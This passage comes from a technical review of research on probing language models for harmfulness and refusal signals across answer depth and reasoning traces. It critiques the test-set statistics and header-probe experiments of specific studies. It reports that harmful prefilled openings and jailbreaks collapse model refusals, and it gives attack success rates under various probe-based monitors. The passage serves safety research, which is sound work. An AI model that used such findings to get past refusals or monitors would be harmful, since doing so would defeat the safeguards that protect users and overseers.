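The data appendix is consistent with harmful answers being scarce, but not with the size of the test set. Its 8:1:1 split into training, validation and test data would leave about 47 of Qwen's 467 unanimous answers for testing, and one error in 47 would give an accuracy of 97.87%, not 98.94%. The results fit an 80:20 split, since a fifth of 467 is 93.4, or 94 when rounded up, and one error in 94 gives 98.94%. A random fifth of the answers would contain 1.8 harmful ones on average, and exactly one about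 30% of the time.

The Llama results point to the same proportion. ForeSight's reported HarmEval scores there, 78.50 and 79.07, fit a test set of 86 answers, a fifth of Llama's 428, if the table's headings for accuracy and F1 are swapped. The accuracy would then be 79.07%, or 68 correct classifications out of 86. A ForeSight variant with preset settings has an F1 of 82.10 on Qwen, which does not fit this reconstruction because no single run on 94 answers with one harmful case could produce it. Some results may therefore come from another split or from an average.

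If the persistence test used the same 94 answers, accuracy says almost nothing about whether the harmful signal lasted:

| Behaviour of the classifier on the 94 Qwen answers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the harmful answer, one false alarm | 98.94% | 83.06 |
| Calls every answer harmless | 98.94% | 49.73 |
| Catches the harmful answer, ten false alarms | 89.36% | 55.49 |

The harm signal could disappear completely between the first row and the second without changing the accuracy. Missing the harmful answer lowers accuracy by at most 1.06 percentage points, so any larger decline must come from harmless answers that the classifier now flags as harmful. A fading harm signal would normally make the classifier flag fewer answers.

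Splitting the data differently would not solve the problem, because Qwen gave only nine unanimously harmful answers in the whole collection. Even a balanced test that reused the training cases could contain at most 18 answers, so each one would change accuracy by 5.6 points. Holding out one harmful answer would leave at most eight for setting the classifier's direction and choosing its settings. WildJailbreak, another collection in the study, would have allowed a more reliable comparison, with 115 unanimously harmful answers from Qwen and 153 from Llama.

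### Explanations for the difference between the models

If the Qwen curve reflects a real weakening, the scores of harmful answers should fall towards those of harmless ones, and the classifier should miss more harmful answers. Separate counts of misses and false alarms would help to test this, but Wang and colleagues don't give them for Qwen. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) reports such counts for models that reason in vectors instead of words. It used 1,000 cases in which the model was primed for misaligned reasoning and 1,000 ordinary ones, with probes trained on a different pair of conditions. Between the first and sixth reasoning positions, misses rose from 113 to 437 and false alarms fell slightly, from 94 to 83, as the primed cases came to resemble the ordinary ones.

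Qwen models seem unlikely to lose harmfulness information in general. Weng and colleagues decoded harmfulness at six positions in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and Zhang and colleagues, who read the assistant header, found a signal in every family they tested. These results don't establish what happened to ForeSight's forecast, because information about a harmful request can survive even if a particular forecast about the answer does not.

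The signal may instead have moved to another direction. Refitting the classifier at later positions would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues did not do so. The Qwen classifier was trained on at most eight harmful examples, so it could also have learned a direction that worked at the first token only by chance.

The scores could also have shifted relative to the fixed threshold. If all of them rose during the answer, more harmless answers would cross the threshold, producing the false alarms that a decline on the 94 answers requires. An AUROC at each position would help distinguish such a shift from a loss in the classifier's ability to rank harmful answers above harmless ones. With one harmful answer, though, it would only give that answer's rank among the 93 others.

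Class imbalance also makes the two accuracy curves hard to compare, because they have different baselines. A classifier that labeled every answer harmless would be about 99% accurate on Qwen and about 63% accurate on Llama. A ten-point drop would mean nine or ten more misclassified answers in either test set. In Qwen, almost all of them would have to be harmless answers, while in Llama they could come from both classes.

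Other work gives little reason to expect Llama to do better in general. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) forecast harmful answers from the prompts and reasoning of seven models, including Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from Llama. They trained single-token probes on four kinds of data. Qwen had the higher AUROC with three of them, including 87.1% against 83.3% with training data from the models' own answers. Llama had the higher AUROC with the fourth, at 55.5% against 39.5%. The probe readings also jumped by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. A curve based on single positions may therefore move a lot for reasons unrelated to depth.

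### Different habits of answering

The two models also refuse differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the refusals of 16 models and found that 77% of those from Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason, often in fixed wording. Only three models mostly refused this way, and Qwen3-8B was not one of them. A frozen classifier should recognise the same short formula at each position more easily than a refusal that goes on to discuss the law, the victims and possible alternatives. Such a discussion could also raise a harm score, because it mentions the harm the model is refusing to assist.

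Short refusals also create a selection problem. An answer has no hidden states after it ends. If the test drops finished answers, later points on the Llama curve come from an increasingly unrepresentative sample, with fewer brief refusals and a larger share of long answers.

Llama may have been given its questions without its chat format. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of any model. On HarmEval, the judges unanimously found 29% of its answers harmful, compared with 1.6% for Qwen. The two studies used different questions, but they may also have used different prompt formats. An example answer in the ForeSight appendix, apparently from Llama, continues with invented turns for both the user and the assistant, which chat models seldom do when the prompt follows their own chat format. If Llama ran without that format,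 the comparison with Qwen would partly be between a model set up as a chat assistant and one that was not.

Qwen's first generated token depends on whether its reasoning mode is on. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model reasons before it answers by default, and it keeps an empty reasoning block when this mode is off. With reasoning on, the first generated token would normally be the same opening marker every time, followed by the reasoning. With it off, the first token could already be part of the answer, such as "I" or "As". Wang and colleagues do not state which mode they used. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that counting tokens from a fixed point can confound comparisons between model families, because their chat templates place different kinds of token at the same offset.

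Wang and colleagues' test does not rule out any of these explanations. The imbalance is the best documented of them, and it is serious enough that the Qwen curve should not count as evidence of decay.

The Llama result is better supported, since the test set probably contained around 30 harmful answers. It indicates that some difference between harmful and harmless answers is represented similarly after the first token. However, that difference may come from the text Llama is writing, because a refusal continues to look like a refusal. The classifier also depended heavily on its training questions. When Wang and colleagues applied it at the same first token to answers from four other collections, its accuracy was between 59% and 70%, again with the table's headings swapped. On three of the four, always choosing the more common label would have been more accurate.

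### Editing the hidden state at the first token

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the learned direction affects what the model writes. They kept the first generated token fixed, shifted its hidden state along the direction, and let the model continue. The same three judges then assessed the complete answers.

| Edit to the hidden state | Classifier's average harm score | Answers judged harmful |
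|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 79.31% |
| Away from harmful | 0.338 | 70.00% |
| Towards harmful | 0.650 | 81.48% |
| Random direction | 0.401 | 74.41% |

The edit almost automatically changes the classifier's score, because it moves the hidden state along the direction the classifier uses. The judges' verdicts are the independent evidence, and they show a modest effect. Moving away from harmful lowered the rate by 9.3 points, but a random edit lowered it by 4.9. Moving towards harmful raised it by only 2.2, although there was less room for an increase.

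The samples may have been small. The first and third percentages match 23 of 29 answers and 22 of 27, though larger groups could also produce them. If each group had about 30 answers, the advantage over a random edit would be one or two answers.

In a related trial, Wang and colleagues replaced the first token of Llama's answers to 25 questions it had answered harmfully. They drew new first tokens until the classifier predicted a low risk or they reached a limit. They found a low-risk token for 21 of the questions, and 17 of the new answers were safe. Some might have become safe with any new token, and the researchers call the trial a preliminary check.

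Both interventions act at the beginning of the answer, so they cannot show that the direction remains active later. Every later token can attend to the edited one, and a different opening leads to different text. The edit can therefore change the whole answer even if no later hidden state has a component along that direction.

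## Reading the assistant header instead of the last generated token

ForeSight's frozen classifier, which seemed to weaken in Qwen but not in Llama, takes its reading at the last generated token. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025), Zhang and colleagues compared this position with the assistant header. They interrupted an answer at a chosen depth, inserted the header again as if a new turn were about to start, and read the hidden state at one of its tokens. Probes at the inserted header distinguished harmful answers from benign ones almost perfectly and clearly outperformed probes at the last generated token.

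### The header experiment

The model processes the few tokens of the inserted header using its stored computations for the conversation so far. It can then continue the answer without the header tokens.

Zhang and colleagues collected 22,000 benign and 11,000 harmful answers to train the probes. Half of the benign answers came from WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and half from WildJailbreak, a dataset made for safety training. The main text implies that the harmful answers came from the same two datasets, but according to the appendix, they all came from a GPT model that the team had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

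Zhang and colleagues sampled every 25th token up to the 500th, which gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, to the examples from all positions together. One set of weights therefore has to work throughout the first 500 tokens, unlike a frozen probe from a single position or a probe refitted at each position.

The nine open models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, and the largest had about 120 billion parameters. Header probes exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the validation examples, where a classifier that always predicted "benign" would have scored 67%.

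To test the probe at greater depths, Zhang and colleagues used the fine-tuned GPT model's answers to harmful requests from four public collections. These answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The team replayed the first part of each one to the tested models and applied the probe without retraining it. The probe flagged nearly 100% of the answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, five times the greatest depth in its training data. On Gemma-2-9B's own answers to seven benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge, it raised false alarms in at most 1.8% of cases. On XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, the rate was 0.4%.

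### Refusals collapse while the probe still works

The models' behaviour changed far more with depth. Once an answer began with harmful text, they usually continued it. On one collection of harmful requests, 25 tokens of such text reduced refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of the four collections, while the header probe flagged at least 99.7%. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed any later refusals.

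Inserting the header also restored many refusals without any probe. When Gemma-2-9B continued from a header inserted at depth 500, it refused 79% to 94% of the requests, depending on the collection. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but its behaviour followed the same pattern. Its refusal rate fell towards 0–15% as the harmful text grew longer, and an approximation of the header raised it to at least 90%.

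Research from the previous year had already given a reason for the collapse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama and Gemma chat models with their base versions, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured, at each token $k$ of the answer, how far the two models' predictions differed:

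$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is zero when both give every possible next token the same probability. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mainly changed how the models start an answer and had hardly changed how they continue a harmful one.

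Changing only the opening of its answers is nearly enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that starts this way rarely continues with the requested help. They give two reasons why training might stop at this shortcut. People who write example answers do not normally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one.

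Two later papers trace the effect to the training gradients, which determine how each weight changes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and decay afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the small gradients on later tokens by a model's tendency to continue in line with the text so far. Its derivation uses a property of the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that token's own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. So once the opening makes the rest of an answer predictable, training has little effect on the later tokens.

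Training can affect later parts of the answer if it is designed to. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a Gemma model trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of requests at depth 500. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that average suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models with a staged training schedule. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it commits to a decision, and the effect of training is spread over that assessment instead of a few opening words.

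All of these measurements are based on word probabilities, so they don't show whether the hidden states still distinguish harmful from harmless text at token 500. A base model and a chat model could represent the harm equally well and both continue writing, in which case the divergence between them would be zero.

### Why the readout position matters

The hidden state at the last generated token mainly serves to predict the next word, which in the middle of a harmful answer may depend on grammar and the current sentence. At the header, the model predicts how an assistant's turn begins. Safety training has taught it to start differently when the context is harmful, so information about harmfulness is directly useful for that prediction.

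In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that models gather safety information at these tokens. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families at the end of the prompt. For harmful requests, attention in some heads (the parallel units of an attention step) shifted from the user's instruction to the template tokens that follow it, which include the header. The models were also more likely to comply when the researchers altered information from the template tokens than when they altered information from the instruction.

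Reading the header also reduces noise. The header contains the same tokens every time, whereas the last generated token may be "the" in one answer and "solvent" in another, which adds variation unrelated to harm. Suppose the harmful and benign averages differ by 2 at both positions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 at the header and 2 at the last generated token. The AUROC is then $\Phi(2/\sqrt{0.5})$, or 0.998, at the header and $\Phi(2/\sqrt{8})$, or 0.76, at the last generated token. A researcher who compared only these scores might conclude that the model had lost the signal, even though the averages differ by the same amount at both positions.

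Using a constant token cannot fully explain why reading the header helps, because when Zhang and colleagues inserted a newline instead, the probe did much worse than with any of the header's special tokens or the word "assistant" alone. The role that training gave these tokens apparently matters too.

That role also makes it harder to tell what the probe detects. In a Gemma example, Zhang and colleagues followed several internal features linked to refusal. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer, then rose sharply at the inserted header. This was a single prompt, and the tool for finding the features came from the base version of the model. Still, the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the last prompt token mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. The header probe may therefore detect that the model is preparing to refuse, as well as the harm in the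 context.

The header is not always the better position. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes 279 jailbreak prompts, across three models, that a probe missed at the last token of the prompt. Readings at the tokens of the original harmful request detected all 279. The template and the text around the request had obscured the signal by the last token.

### Persistence or new evidence

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety signal persists at any depth, but their depth plots suggest that much of the result comes from the header state responding to harmful text as it accumulates in the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the header states of harmful and benign answers overlap at depth 0 and separate as the answers grow longer. If the header reflected a judgement that the model had formed from the request and then kept, the two groups should already be separate at depth 0.

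The plots are also weak evidence for claims about depth in either direction. Zhang and colleagues made them with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. It does not preserve directions in the original space, so groups that a linear probe could separate perfectly in 4,096 dimensions may overlap in the plot. The accuracy printed beside each plot comes from a classifier trained on the plot's two coordinates. The reduction to two dimensions could explain why the groups look mixed at depth 0, even though other researchers have separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at the end of the prompt.

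The same problem affects the finding that last-token states become more entangled as depth increases, which is the closest the study comes to a decay curve. That finding rests on two-dimensional maps of one layer of one model. The comparison in the full space combines all depths, so it shows that last-token probes are worse overall but can't show whether they get worse with depth. Leong and colleagues had more success with generated tokens. They trained probes at the template positions and applied them unchanged to the first 50 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was fairly high and consistent across those tokens.

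Another concern is that a single fine-tuned GPT model wrote all the harmful answers, both for training and for the test at 2,500 tokens, and none of the benign ones. The published samples promise exhaustive detail and then use numbered headings, so a probe could score well by recognising that style. Near-perfect scores are easy to get from surface features. In the LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, for example, harmfulness probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even on the earliest checkpoints of a model's training, close to random initialisation, probably because a few words were enough to identify the harmful examples.

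Style is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also ran four kinds of jailbreak in which the tested models wrote their own answers, and checked each answer every 25 tokens. The table shows the average attack success rate on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | Header inserted, model may refuse | Header inserted, probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
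| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The probe therefore works on text that the GPT model did not write. The figures count an attack as stopped if any one check flags it, so they do not show that the signal was present at every depth. But they do show that a probe can detect many attacks that the model does not refuse. After an inserted header, Ministral failed to refuse in 60% of the attacks, while a linear probe on the same header missed only 2%.

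Replay also makes the deepest readings harder to interpret, because the tested models' hidden states might partly reflect the mismatch between a refusal they would have given and the compliance in the context. The jailbreak results make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't provide evidence at 2,500 tokens of self-written text.

Inserting a header also makes the model do a computation it would not otherwise do. The header tokens can attend to the request and the entire answer, and their hidden states combine information from both. A successful probe therefore shows that the model can still infer that the context is harmful when the header triggers that computation, but not that its hidden states represented this while it was generating the answer.

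### Checks at the moment harmful text appears

A second method of prompting the model mid-answer gives a less steady picture. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, are a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, appends the words "Note that this is" to the unfinished answer and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

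$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(d_i \mid \text{conversation so far},\ d_{<i}\big),$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low value means that the phrase fits. This is a measure of the model's output, so it needs no access to hidden states.

In an illustration with one type of jailbreak, the check worked best just after harmful content appeared and much less well when run later. The full tests showed the same pattern, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. Under one attack, the model's answers were safe 26.7% of the time without a defence, 28.8% with a single check at the end, and 93.1% with checks at a random 5% of the generated tokens. The end check helped a Mistral model much more, raising the share of safe answers from 15.2% to 86.9%, while checks during generation raised it to 98.8%. The checks used a copy of each model with a little extra training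 to sharpen the contrast.

Part of the gain must come from repeated checks, since an answer of 400 tokens gets about 20 of them at the 5% rate and a single low value is enough to stop it. The end of an answer is also an unusual place to read, since many answers close with a harmless summary. Even so, 28.8% is hard to reconcile with a signal that persists once the model has processed something harmful. The header results do not contradict that 28.8%, because the replayed answers stayed harmful until the reading. Both sets of results would make sense if the measurements depend heavily on how recent the harmful text is.

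*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that inserts nothing. It reads the hidden states that Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model produce anyway as they write. One of its three components learns to predict whether harmful text is about to begin. If the harmful part starts at token $o$, the label at token $t$ is

$$z_t = \mathbb{1}\,[\,0 \le o - t \le H\,],$$

which is 1 only within the last $H$ tokens before that point or at the point itself. Another component learns to lower the score for safe and supportive text, and its training data include harmless answers to harmful prompts. The last component compares safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so the request alone cannot tell it which is which.

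With Qwen3-8B, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.71 on a set of unsafe dialogues and 0.86 on a set of harmful advice. These scores are far below the header results, but the harm in both sets is often implicit and politely worded, so the difference cannot be attributed to the readout position. The scores also provide little evidence about whether the user's intent persists, because a monitor with these labels should give a harmful request a low score while the answer remains harmless.

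### A harmful request followed by harmless text

That combination would separate memory of the request from detection of harmful text. The two explanations agree whenever the request and the text are both harmful or both harmless, and they disagree in the mixed cases:

| Request | Text so far | Expected score if it reflects the request | Expected score if it reflects the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | High | High |
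| Harmful | Harmless | High | Low |
| Harmless | Harmful | Low | High |
| Harmless | Harmless | Low | Low |

Zhang and colleagues pair harmful requests with harmful text in their harmful examples, but they do not say whether any of the benign answers from WildJailbreak responded to a harmful request. If some did, the probe learned to give low scores in cases where a persistent representation of the request should keep the score high.

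A cleaner comparison would place the same 500 harmless tokens after a harmful request and after a harmless one. Because those tokens are identical, any consistent difference at the inserted header would have to come from the request. This comparison wouldn't show whether the difference reached the header directly from the request or through the tokens in between, so it would also need a measurement at the last generated token.

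A low score from the existing header probe would be harder to interpret. The request's harmfulness might have become unreadable, or the probe might have learned to detect only harmful text. Training a new probe on the paired cases would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe could separate the two requests after 500 harmless tokens, the model would still represent the difference, even though the original probe did not detect it.

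## Harmfulness and refusal during a long reasoning trace

A reasoning trace always ends with the same marker tokens, which are a natural counterpart to an inserted header. When researchers tracked harmfulness and refusal along such traces, probes could detect harmfulness at every point tested, though less well in the middle. How the refusal signal changes along the trace depends on the model and on how the signal is measured.

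### Attention updates, MLP updates and refusal writing

Weng and colleagues measured separately what the attention step and the MLP step add to a token's residual stream. If $x_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell.$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $m_\ell$ is the MLP update. Weng and colleagues trained a linear probe on each kind of update at every layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with closely matched sentence structures. An update can contain harmfulness information that the residual stream already had, so they also compared probes on the hidden state before and after each update. They tested 18 pairs of models, each with a base version and a chat version. Probes on attention updates had a higher average AUROC than probes on MLP updates in all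 36 models. In the early layers, attention updates also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate in the hidden state. MLP updates added almost no separation. The chat versions were not systematically better than the base versions, so most of this ability develops before chat training.

For refusal, the researchers used two lists of eight words. The refusal list $\mathcal{R}$ includes "I", "sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance list $\mathcal{C}$ includes "Sure", "Here" and "First". The refusal evidence score of a hidden state $h$ is

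$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_w(h)$ is the score that the model's output step would give word $w$ if $h$ were the final hidden state. The refusal writing score of an update is the change it makes to this quantity. For the MLP at layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{RWS}_\ell^{M} = \mathrm{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \mathrm{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}}).$$

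An MLP that favoured refusal words after every prompt would have a high score without responding to harm. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, then add up the differences over all layers:

$$S^{M}(t) = \sum_\ell \left( \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}^{M}_{\ell,\text{harmful}}(t) - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}^{M}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}(t) \right).$$

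$S^{A}(t)$ is the corresponding total for attention. Adding the two totals cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the change from the first layer to the last. Just before an answer starts, harmful and harmless cases have the same marker token and therefore the same initial vector, so the combined total is the difference between the two cases in the model's output log-odds of a refusal word over a compliance word. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, the totals were 16.73 for the MLPs and −1.94 for attention, or 14.79 together. These are natural logarithms, so a typical harmful request raised the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word by a factor of more than two million.

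### Six positions from the prompt to the answer

Weng and colleagues tracked both measures through the reasoning of three Qwen3 and three Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They took readings at six points, three within the reasoning (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through) and three at the marker tokens around it.

Harmfulness was decodable above chance at all six positions, but the AUROC followed a rough U shape, falling within the reasoning and recovering at the start of the answer. Probes on attention updates scored higher than probes on MLP updates within the reasoning, and the gap closed at the marker tokens on either side. The researchers plot the medians across models without stating the individual values. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled labels. These probes stayed near chance, so the procedure is unlikely to produce high scores regardless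 of the labels, for example through overlap between training and test data. The original probes could still have been detecting the words in the trace rather than a memory of the request, because a trace about a harmful request contains different words from a trace about a harmless one.

Weng and colleagues suggest that reasoning tokens have to encode a lot of task content, which dilutes the harmfulness signal without removing it. A change in noise could produce the same curve, because the marker tokens are identical in every case while the reasoning tokens vary. The paper specifies a separate probe for each model and layer but does not say whether each position had its own. If one probe served all positions, the dip could come from a change of format. The recovery also has more than one explanation, since the last marker token can attend directly to the request as well as to everything in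 between.

The positions are fractions of each trace, so the midpoint is token 150 in a 300-token trace and token 3,000 in a 6,000-token trace. The U shape is therefore weak evidence of how the signal changes with the number of tokens generated.

For refusal, by contrast, the total written by the MLPs stayed low at all three points within the reasoning and did not build up from one to the next. It jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer, but attention showed no comparable rise. With reasoning switched off, the medians at the start of the answer were 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention, so the jump doesn't require a reasoning trace.

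The result was not specific to the chosen words. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a list in which "I" represents refusal, and with lists taken from the openings of each model's own refusals and compliant answers. For Qwen3-8B, the MLP totals were:

| Word lists | Highest of the three points in the reasoning | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 1.73 | 18.72 |
| "I" as the refusal word | −3.18 | 21.82 |
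| Three words per side from the model's answers | 0.59 | 21.91 |
| Eight words per side from the model's answers | 2.32 | 12.32 |

However, all of these lists consist of words that typically begin an answer. In the middle of a sentence about reaction temperatures, neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is a likely next word, so the score would probably stay low even if the model's internal state had already determined that it would refuse. The jump shows where refusal starts to dominate the choice of the next word, which may be long after the refusal was determined.

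An intervention in the same study suggests that the reasoning trace had often largely determined whether the model would refuse before the answer began. Weng and colleagues took attention updates from a harmful request and inserted them into the processing of a matched harmless one, in a few selected layers and only at the position before the answer. With reasoning off, this raised refusals of the harmless requests from 11 to 39 out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and from 14 to 58 in Gemma 4 12B. After a reasoning trace, refusals rose only from 7 to 9 and from 8 to 9, respectively. The selected layers differed between the two modes, and the intervention had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B in either mode. For the other two models, the most likely explanation is that a change at one position could not override an answer that the finished trace had already largely determined.

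### A forecast from the first reasoning token

Other evidence suggests that the outcome is settled even earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried to predict from the first token of the reasoning whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones that tend to provoke needless refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labeled it as one.

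The researchers reduced the last-layer hidden state of the first reasoning token to 100 dimensions and trained a linear probe on it. Their text gives AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.948 across the models, and balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76.3% to 87.8%. Their table gives higher AUROCs for harmful and benign prompts pooled, from 0.897 for Phi-4-Reasoning to 0.971 for Qwen3-8B, so the text's lower range presumably describes the two kinds of prompt separately.

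This probe forecasts refusal, which is different from detecting harmfulness. GPT-OSS-20B refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts in the main test pool, but also 44.9% of the benign ones, and Qwen3-8B answered 86.9% of the harmful prompts. Given the four models' refusal rates, predicting refusal solely from whether a prompt was harmful would give an AUROC of at most about 0.65. The first-token probe must use information more specific to the model's likely response.

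As a text-only control, Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the identity of the first reasoning token. Its AUROC was 0.499 for Qwen, 0.500 for Olmo, 0.515 for Phi and 0.601 for GPT-OSS. The forecast therefore does not come from the first word, as it could in a visible answer, where an opening "I" can indicate a refusal. But the probe would also score near chance if nearly every trace began with the same word, and Olmo's score of exactly 0.500, with no variation, suggests that its traces did.

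A classifier trained on the full text of the prompt would have been a stronger baseline. The model has processed the whole prompt by the first reasoning token, so a probe there could predict refusal of benign prompts partly by recognising the style of the collection they came from. Refusal rates varied widely between collections, and GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the benign prompts in one and 3.0% in another. Probes at 20 positions within the prompt performed poorly until close to its end. This shows when refusal becomes predictable, but not what the prediction relies on.

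To follow the separation through the trace, Ri and colleagues used a version of Fisher's discriminant ratio:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}.$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ is the average hidden state a fraction $t$ of the way through the reasoning for traces that end in refusal, and $\mu_C(t)$ is the same average for traces that end in compliance. The denominator is the total variance within the two groups. In all four models, $J(t)$ was high at the first token, fell during the body of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five further models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, showed the same pattern.

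The curve resembles the one from Weng and colleagues, but it compares eventual refusals with eventual compliance, while theirs compares harmful with harmless requests. The denominator of $J(t)$ also includes variation in every direction, much of it unrelated to refusal. Hidden states in the middle of a trace vary with the word and the subject matter, which can lower $J(t)$ even if a linear probe could ignore that variation. Training a probe at each point of the trace would show how much of the valley is a real loss of predictive information.

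### Fixing and resampling the trace

Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly completes a decision about whether to refuse that is already visible at the start. They cut each trace after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that were refusals. This is 0 when the answers are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. If a coin flip decided each of the eight answers, the average would be 0.875. The observed average was below 0.2 even at the 20% cut.

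But answers from the same cut can agree even if later reasoning changes the outcome. For example, all eight answers could be refusals when a trace is cut at 20% and harmful when it is cut at 80%, and the disagreement would be zero at both cuts. When the same researchers compared answers with and without reasoning, the majority outcome changed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Reasoning made GPT-OSS refuse more and the other three models comply more, so no model improved on both harmful and benign prompts.

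In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested the effect of the trace more directly. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five traces and sampled five answers from each trace. A language model scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, detailed compliance. If the trace had no influence, answers from the same trace should differ as much as answers from different traces.

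| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect somewhat, because a standard deviation from 5 answers tends to be smaller than one from 25. Suppose 24 of a prompt's answers score 0 and one scores 1 by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Calculated separately for each of the five traces, it is 0.4 for one trace and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. This could explain part of the halving in the DeepSeek models, but the drop in GPT-OSS is too large to be explained by this alone.

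Results for individual prompts are more convincing. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked to explain identity theft, ten answers were sampled from each of five reasoning traces. All ten complied fully for two of the traces, and all ten refused for the other three. If the answers depended only on the prompt, they would almost never split this cleanly by trace.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested how early in a trace the outcome was settled. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times. They used 32 prompts per model for which the outcome clearly depended on the trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation in outcomes disappeared early, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS, it declined gradually through the reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason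 about safety policies, whereas the DeepSeek model learned by imitating a larger model's traces, but the two also differ in size and architecture.

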